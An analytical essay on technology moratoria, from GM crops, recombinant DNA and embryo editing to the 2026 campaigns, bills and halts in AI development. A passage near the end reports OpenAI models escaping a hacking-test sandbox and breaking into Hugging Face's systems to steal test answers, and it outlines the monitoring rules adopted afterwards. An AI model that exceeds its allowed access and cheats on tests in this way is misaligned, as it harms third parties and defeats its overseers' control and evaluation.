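Scientists can now change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM law covered plants produced by these methods, which risked extending Europe's halt on GM crops to a new technology. After years of argument, the European Parliament passed a new regulation for these plants on 17 June 2026, by 431 votes to 201 (Royère-Koonings 2026, *EU Adopts NGT Law*). It entered into force in July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028 (European Commission).

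The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a few changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced, and are exempt from most GM rules. Their seed bags must be labelled, but food made from them need not be. Category 2 plants have larger changes and still need a risk assessment, approval and labels, and any EU country can ban farmers from growing them. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

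Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide can't be in category 1, however small the change. These two traits made GM crops successful in the Americas. The new regulation therefore exempts a new technology from the old restrictions but keeps them on the crops that people protested against in the 1990s.

### Did the halt on modified crops do harm?

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies. On average, farmers who adopted GM crops used 37% less chemical pesticide, had 22% higher yields and earned 68% more profit. The gains in yield and profit were larger in developing countries. Averages like these can overstate the technology's benefits, because the farmers who adopt it first may be better farmers.

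*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, found no convincing evidence that GM foods on the market were more dangerous to eat than other foods. It also found no evidence that GM crops had made US crop yields rise faster than before. In many places, weeds had become resistant to the main weedkiller, and farmers responded by spraying more or using additional chemicals.

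Europe's halt on GM crops probably did little harm to Europeans, who were rich and had good harvests without them. The early health fears seem to have been wrong, but some opponents objected mainly to a few companies owning seed patents, a concern that safety tests could not resolve.

The halt may have done more harm in Africa. During a severe food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was GM. Zambia's president called the maize poison, and officials also worried that farmers might plant it and lose customers in Europe. Many African governments later banned GM crops or left them unapproved for years, although their farmers might have gained more from insect-resistant maize than European farmers would.

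### Why the two halts differed

Opponents of both technologies won where a minority could block a decision. Suffolk County could stop a reactor that the federal government wanted, and five governments could stop crops that the European Commission considered safe. French opponents of nuclear power had no such veto. American opponents of GM crops had little chance to boycott them, because most American food carried no GM label until 2022.

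Opponents were also helped by the fact that both technologies had substitutes. Germany could burn coal instead of uranium, and European farmers could plant ordinary maize, which was good enough that hardly anyone in Europe noticed a loss. Burning coal killed people, but the victims did not know that coal was the cause. The opponents therefore did not have to ask the public to accept a loss or harm that it could easily see.

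When some countries gave up nuclear power, others mostly did not follow. AI Impacts notes that attitudes to reactors differ greatly even between neighbours such as France and Italy. China had no working commercial reactor at the time of Chernobyl, but it now has 61 and is building nearly 40 more, according to Fortune. Germany's exit from nuclear power gave Chinese utilities no reason to stop, because they sell their electricity in China.

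Europe's refusal of GM food also affected what farmers grew elsewhere, because they wanted to sell to Europeans. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a GM wheat it had developed to survive its weedkiller, after North American farmers worried that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their whole harvest if any of it got mixed in. The same farmers kept planting GM soya because Europeans still bought it as pig feed.

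## When have scientists held back their own research?

In the 1970s, molecular biologists became worried about genetic engineering and stopped some of their own experiments. European shoppers didn't start to worry about it until more than twenty years later. Researchers in a few other fields have since followed the biologists' example. Scientists can act earlier than workers or shoppers, often before anyone has a product to sell.

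### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into the bacterium *E. coli*. She described the plan on a summer course. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, one of her teachers, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer gene from person to person, and he urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the project, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

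By 1973 other researchers could join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the new organisms from spreading. They admitted they had no evidence of actual harm.

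Some scientists protested the recombinant DNA pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, 155 people, including 21 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards.

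In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed that the safeguards should be stronger for experiments with a higher estimated risk. They still wanted scientists to put off a few experiments, such as those using DNA from very dangerous germs. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the principle into detailed rules. The safest experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while the riskiest needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

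Researchers who broke the rules could lose their NIH funding. Companies did not have to follow the rules, but most did. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held angry hearings and set up its own committee to inspect laboratories.

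The NIH relaxed its rules as the experiments continued without causing harm. It made a general revision in December 1978, reduced the rules twice more in 1980, and in July 1981 exempted research with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the 1978 revision also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. In December 2019, the NIH replaced the committee that oversaw the rules (Hammond 2020, *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*).

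The pause and the rules did little to slow the technology. Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved the product in 1982. The rules inconvenienced Genentech's rivals. A Harvard team took its insulin experiment to a military laboratory in England because it needed the highest level of containment. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules while trying to clone the insulin gene.

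### What Asilomar left out

The scientists at the Asilomar conference had much to gain from being allowed to continue. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed Berg's letter, and Boyer went on to co-found Genentech. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the attendees were making public policy "in private". One group of critical scientists stayed away and sent an open letter calling for the public to take part directly.

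Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* also complains that the organisers excluded ethics and biosecurity (protection against deliberate misuse). The complaint about ethics is slightly overstated, since the organisers' own account, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues), lists ethical and legal concerns as one of the meeting's five subjects. But the scientists mostly discussed laboratory accidents. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* points out that Matthew Meselson, a geneticist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, was not there. The conference also did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms by companies, which Europeans later protested against.

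The critics are right that the participants had no mandate to decide these questions for everyone else. But the narrow agenda probably helped them agree. Four days was enough for biologists to work out how to keep bacteria inside a building, but not to settle whether people should redesign their children. If they had made the pause depend on answering that question, their colleagues would probably have stopped observing it.

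### Human cloning

Within weeks of the news about Dolly the sheep in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off too. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998, and Britain made the practice a crime in 2001. Congress has never banned it, although some states have. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person in the 29 years since Dolly.

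Many people reject human cloning on principle, but scientists have had other reasons not to attempt it. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported that they had put 79 cloned embryos into 21 female monkeys and got two healthy infants. No responsible doctor could offer a woman those odds, and few people would want a clone when IVF or a donor can give them a child. Animal cloning has continued because people will pay for it. One American company charges about $50,000 to clone a pet dog. The ban on human cloning has therefore never had to stop a safe procedure that many people wanted.

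### Editing embryos

CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier to edit the genes of embryos. In March 2015 a group of biologists, including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium on using such methods to make changes that children would inherit. Late that year Congress barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and has kept renewing the ban.

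In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Most scientists condemned him, because nobody knew what damage the editing had done and because doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Joy had said in 2000 that relinquishment would require scientists brave enough to report wrongdoing. He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans beforehand, and some objected, but none of them publicly raised the alarm.

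In 2019 Paul Berg, Eric Lander and 16 others proposed a moratorium on heritable human genome editing of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies asked for ten years. ISCT (2025), one of the three, cited the lack of evidence that editing was safe, the small number of patients who would need it and the lack of ethical agreement. The organisations also have their own interests to protect, since their members treat patients who have already been born and another scandal could damage the whole industry.

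They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), because companies had started to challenge the norm. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, three American start-ups were considering embryo editing in 2025. Manhattan Genomics, one of the three, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. Its founder says it is only doing preliminary research and will publish the results before considering any trial.

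The technique is improving too. In June 2026 teams at Columbia and Cambridge universities reported using base editing on early human embryos, a method that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. The Columbia team found no damage to the chromosomes, as Hurt (2026) reports in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*, but it still considers clinical use premature. Some embryos had the change in only some of their cells, and the researchers found unintended changes to other genes, according to ENTER.CO's *Bebés modificados genéticamente*. Amander Clark, a biologist in Los Angeles who took no part in the work, told reporters that six years earlier she had thought editing human embryos had no future, but she now thinks doctors might one day use it in IVF, according to diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*.

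### Principle, safety or weak demand?

Scientists' public objections to editing embryos are mostly about safety, so they will weaken if the technique becomes safe. ENTER.CO cites a survey in which most people in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain supported editing embryos to prevent a serious or life-threatening disease. This suggests most people there don't object in principle to changes that later generations inherit. They are closer to Habermas, who would allow parents to prevent extreme evils, than to McKibben, who would forbid any inherited change.

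About 70 countries prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos, but few patients have had much reason to challenge these laws. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can use IVF and choose an embryo without the mutation. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a couple for whom this hasn't worked. Nicole Ezra inherited a mutation that often causes bowel cancer, and doctors removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband got one healthy embryo, but she miscarried. They have invested in the startup, Origin, and given it three affected embryos for research. On average, half of her embryos should be free of the mutation, so editing would mainly give couples like them more embryos to try. Couples who can't produce any healthy embryos are very rare.

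Parents who want to improve a healthy child could be a much larger market. Companies already screen embryos for height and predicted IQ. In June 2025 about 100 people attended a meeting in Berkeley, where Undark reported clear interest in engineering smarter and stronger children. Tie says Origin has no such plans. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that he doesn't believe the companies are honest about their reasons. He said they are really in the business of improving babies.

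The norm against editing embryos therefore rests mainly on safety when the aim is to prevent disease, and more on principle when the aim is enhancement. Weak demand has so far made both parts of the norm easier to defend. Another common objection is that an inherited change is permanent. In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that scientists may become able to reverse such edits. That would partly answer Lander's worry about changes that descendants cannot undo, but a girl would still know that her parents had designed her.

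Governments have not settled the question either. South Africa withdrew a section on heritable editing from its research ethics guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patients' advocates objected. In October 2026 it began a public consultation on whether to allow the practice, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

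### Solar geoengineering

The best-known proposal for solar geoengineering is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. That year Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an argument for studying it. The field was so small that one respected member could end the taboo. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year on the subject, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

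Outdoor experiments were harder to start. Harvard researchers planned one called SCoPEx to release a small amount of particles from a balloon and measure their effects. They first wanted to test the balloon and its equipment over northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing anything. In February 2021, Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, asked them to cancel the test. About a month later, the university's advisory committee put it on hold, and the Swedish company that was going to launch the balloon withdrew. Harrison dates the letter to 2022, but that must be wrong, because Harrison also writes that the committee responded by putting the test on hold "until 2022". Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without ever flying the balloon.

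Most of the researchers involved had not wanted to stop. Outsiders persuaded a committee and a contractor, and a university that cared about its reputation accepted the result. The opponents mainly argued that a technical remedy would make governments less willing to cut emissions, and that geoengineering could have catastrophic side effects. AI Impacts points out that the second argument is circular, because governments won't use geoengineering until someone has shown that it is safe, and nobody can show that without experiments.

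People outside universities have been less cautious. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", released balloons carrying sulphur in Mexico without asking the government, which announced a ban in January 2023. Each flight released less than 10 grams, whereas an airliner emits about 100 grams a minute, so the launches were closer to a publicity stunt than to geoengineering. In Britain, an independent researcher launched similar balloons in 2021 and 2022 with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

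Larger sums followed. In May 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. That October the start-up Stardust, which is developing its own reflective particles and hopes to sell its system to governments, raised $60 million. But Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida did in 2025, partly because some voters believe that aircraft are already spraying them with chemicals.

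Scientists held back from experiments for about 15 years after Crutzen's article, but this restraint was strongest in universities. No country has tried to cool the planet, partly because the benefits would be distant and shared with other countries.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had been working towards it, out of curiosity and because mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and might make long-lasting drugs.

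In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack them. If mirror bacteria could find enough food, they might then spread through people, animals and plants. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had given up her own attempt to build a mirror cell.

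The scientists who warned against making a mirror bacterium thought it was at least ten years away, so they were giving up a distant goal rather than a working technology. They also proposed to keep most of what was useful. Chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without a living mirror cell, and the scientists did not ask them to stop.

Scientists discussed the warning further in 2025, at meetings in Paris and Manchester and at an anniversary gathering at Asilomar. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells. The main disagreement is now about where to stop. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs far more cheaply than chemists can, but building one would also be one of the hardest steps towards a mirror cell. A laboratory in China has been working towards a mirror ribosome for years. If only the finished cell is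 off limits, scientists may approach it step by step until the last step is easy, but a limit at the ribosome would require chemists to give up a cheaper way to make mirror drugs.

### Ethics boards and vaccine trials

A norm becomes much stronger when an institution enforces it, as with human challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose. An independent ethics board must approve almost any medical study on people. Researchers who ignore the board can lose their jobs, and journals and drug regulators may refuse their results, so one scientist who doesn't share the norm can't simply go ahead the way He Jiankui did.

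In 2020 tens of thousands of people volunteered for covid challenge trials, but the first began only in March 2021, in Britain, after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts thinks that earlier trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. Opponents of such trials often mention the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Those doctors deceived the men, whereas the covid volunteers knew what they were agreeing to. Ethics boards became cautious in response to real abuses, but in this case their caution may have led to more deaths.

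### Why these scientists could stop

The fields were small. Berg could gather much of his field at one conference centre, and only a few laboratories had the skill to work towards mirror life. Scientists in each field shared journals and standards of conduct, and cared what their colleagues thought of them. Most also depended on public money or universities, so a funder could enforce what a conference had agreed. The NIH could do this without waiting for Congress.

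The scientists also gave up little by stopping. Berg's colleagues paused for seven months, and Adamala dropped a project that might have taken decades. Once companies could make money from recombinant DNA, the rules lasted partly because they allowed the work to go on. Biotechnology firms around Boston welcomed local safety laws, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, because they wanted to know in advance what they would have to do. The norms on geoengineering and embryo editing have come under more pressure since private investors entered those fields.

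Scientists may fail to hold back their research even when their field is small and little profit is at stake. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions because he feared it would help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, one of only a few groups involved, published anyway because he did not want to lose credit for a discovery that others might announce first. The effort to withhold publication then collapsed for about a year.

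### Did AI research ever meet these conditions?

For about fifty years AI research met most of these conditions. It was a small academic field that lived largely on public money and earned little profit. Funders could slow it, as the British government did when it cut support for most AI research after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. But Lighthill complained that AI had achieved too little, not that it was dangerous. Researchers could have stopped, but they had no shared reason to do so. Weizenbaum's objections persuaded few of his colleagues, and hardly any of them feared a catastrophe.

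Many researchers came to share that fear only as companies took over the field. Harrison thinks protests against AI might have worked best in the 2010s, when universities still dominated research. But that opportunity was limited, because companies moved in early in the decade. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto built a program that recognised images far better than its rivals, and within six months Google had bought their company. AI researchers held their own conference at Asilomar in 2017 and agreed on a list of principles, but did not pause any research.

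Individual researchers and companies have held back since then, with little effect. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Two researchers at Brown University had made their own version by August, and OpenAI released the original in November. In February 2020 Joe Redmon, who created a popular program for recognising objects in images, said he had stopped such research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. Other programmers released an improved version of his program two months later.

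AI research is now far too large for an agreement like Berg's. The NeurIPS conference alone received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. However, only a few companies can afford to build frontier AI. Their leaders could meet more easily than the biologists did, but an agreement would require them to give up much more than the biologists' seven months of laboratory work. Their researchers can sign open letters, but no public funder can enforce what the researchers ask for. AI Impacts suggests considering something like medical ethics boards for AI. Such boards have power over doctors because universities, journals and regulators back them, but an AI company can train a model with its own money and sell it without publishing a paper.

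## What have campaigns to pause AI achieved?

Since 2023, campaigners have asked AI companies to pause their work and governments to require a pause. No company is known to have stopped at the campaigners' request, and no national legislature has passed a ban. But lawmakers in two countries have proposed one, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for a way to slow down. AI development did stop briefly several times in 2026, mainly because of accidents and government orders.

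### Letters and marches

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed (Morgan, 2026), including leading researchers such as Bengio and Russell. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to support the letter. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, four months after the letter was published.

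No laboratory paused. That April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but the letter was probably not the reason. He criticised it, and OpenAI had probably planned a gap between its largest models anyway.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", according to Time. It was easy for them to sign because it called for no restrictions. Company leaders have generally been more willing to endorse warnings than limits on their own work.

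The superintelligence statement of October 2025 asked for a ban with no end date. This went further than the 2023 letter, but it would have affected fewer products because nobody had built a superintelligence. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, who had advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, cites them as proof of political momentum. The statement had no visible effect on what companies built.

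The 2026 marches were small but growing. The London march in February had about 300 people at its peak, and its organisers counted 500 over the day, according to Transformer. A protest there the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. On 21 March about 200 people joined the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that earlier protests there had drawn closer to 25. Hundreds marched in London again later in the year to demand a moratorium, according to Yeni Şafak.

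Michaël Trazzi, who organised the San Francisco march, chose a demand he thought AI companies' employees and leaders could support. In September 2025 he and another protester, Denys Sheremet, had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office for two and a half weeks. They asked Google to promise to stop releasing models if every other company did the same. Four months later a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause that all the other companies joined, and he answered, "I think so."

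Trazzi considers the hunger strike a success, but Hassabis gave up nothing by his answer and might have said the same without the strike. The demand was sensible, because a company can keep a conditional promise without falling behind its rivals.

Also in March 2026, a broad group of organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The signatories included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the parents' group Parents RISE!, PauseAI and ControlAI. The declaration was not binding, but it brought unions and religious groups together with people who fear human extinction from AI.

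### Bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently ban any AI that surpasses people in most kinds of thinking or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of less powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a press release in the Orlando Advocate.

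The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the department could change each year. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twice that many, so the bill would cover every frontier model. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release ones they had kept private, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

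The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president. A president who wanted faster progress could staff the department within months and approve weak rules, while one who opposed AI could leave posts empty for years. The permanent ban might require a court to decide whether a product already on sale was illegal, because leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia now speak of the arrival of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines this as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

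Neither chamber has voted on the bill, which is with the Senate commerce committee and the House oversight committee. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants them to treat the ban and the pause as priorities from their first day in control. Both versions of the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. The bill would then need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have used the word as a grander name for AI in general, but he also said he would not rein it in.

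In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, written by ControlAI, on 8 September. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage the country's security because it can subvert or displace human authorities. Nobody could safely test a finished system against that definition, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources from which a developer might build such a system.

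More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said it was unlikely to get much further. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

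British politicians have become more interested in milder controls. A Commons committee has called for a regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was near a "tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, and independent checks, but he did not propose a ban or a pause.

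Campaigners may have made these measures look moderate by asking for much more, but other causes are easier to see. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyberattack, probably carried out with AI tools, and the government's AI Security Institute had warned Burnham in a letter on 29 November that AI could outpace human control. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

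After nuclear accidents, opponents did best where they already had a plan and some power to carry it out. ControlAI had a bill ready when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers in July 2026, so it could respond within weeks. It had the support of some lawmakers but not of either government.

### What AI company employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that break-in, 1,134 people who worked for AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Almost a quarter signed anonymously (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The named signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The number of signatories passed 1,300 within a week.

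More than 1,200 AI workers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop a way to slow every leading AI developer at once, which they said did not yet exist. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They did not ask for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said that "they don't want a pause".

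Support for the letter differed between companies. Andrew Trask compared the list of signatories with the number of employees on LinkedIn, in a count reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories were a small share of the workforce, but they included many of the most senior researchers.

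OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement is good evidence that many people inside the companies are worried. Because the two companies supported it, it is weaker evidence that employees can force their employers to do something the employers don't want to do.

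Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies' leaders "could just stop". The signatories answer that a company that stopped alone would be overtaken by a less careful rival. This is plausible for a long pause. But OpenAI halted some of its work twice in the following months and still released a model in November that was roughly level with the best in the world. Short pauses by a single company seem to set it back less than the statement implies.

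Soares thought the statement too soft. He complained that it began with AI's promise and treated security measures and oversight as answers to superintelligence, though he thinks neither could control it. Miotti objects to the aim itself, arguing that slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction and that only a ban would help. Whether he is right depends on whether researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer.

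Some insiders have gone further on their own. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), stayed, but he agreed with much of this and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind publicly supported the Sanders bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

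"Pacing the Frontier" did get some response. Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in August, and Altman said he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. OpenAI has since promised to advocate international standards for when development should slow or stop. But in September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, answered the insiders' warnings by saying, "We can't pause", because China would not. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The audits would have been a much smaller burden than a pause.

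### What interrupted AI development in 2026

Five interruptions are public, and campaigners did not directly cause any of them.

| Interruption | How long it lasted | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, early summer | Several weeks | The state, through export controls |
| OpenAI delays the full release of GPT-5.6, early summer | Until officials accepted restricted versions | The state |
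| OpenAI stops some training of its newest models, announced 18 August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | An incident |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November | Company rules |

The government acted because of what the models could do. In April, Anthropic had revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Nolan reports that officials delayed GPT-5.6 because it had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. The only compulsory delay therefore came from an administration that rejected a pause. It restricted who could use particular models but did not stop the companies from training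 new ones.

The August halt followed the break-in that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July. Two of its models were taking a test of hacking skill when they escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI also cited its own rapid progress, which it said had made better safeguards more urgent.

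OpenAI then adopted a rule that could cause more interruptions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the training run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second halt. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. Company rules also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

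Campaigners might still deserve some indirect credit. People who feared catastrophe argued for years that companies should test for dangerous behaviour and stop when they found it, and some of those people now work on safety at OpenAI. But OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stop a program that was breaking into other companies' computers, such as the risk of lawsuits. Nobody can say how much longer OpenAI would have taken to stop it without a campaign.

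The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the halts did. Its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the same chips can do about 17% less of that work. But if OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year, as in Gan's scenario, it would make up the loss in less than two months. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

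### Did progress slow?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale so that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. GPT-6 Astra, which came out soon after OpenAI's August halt, scored 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later.

The best score therefore rose 24 points in about 15 months, or roughly 19 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI had calculated a usual rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. By this measure, AI advanced faster in the year of the marches, bills and halts than before.

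Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the British Parliament that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models had considerably exceeded that trend. Doubling every five months makes the tasks more than five times as long each year.

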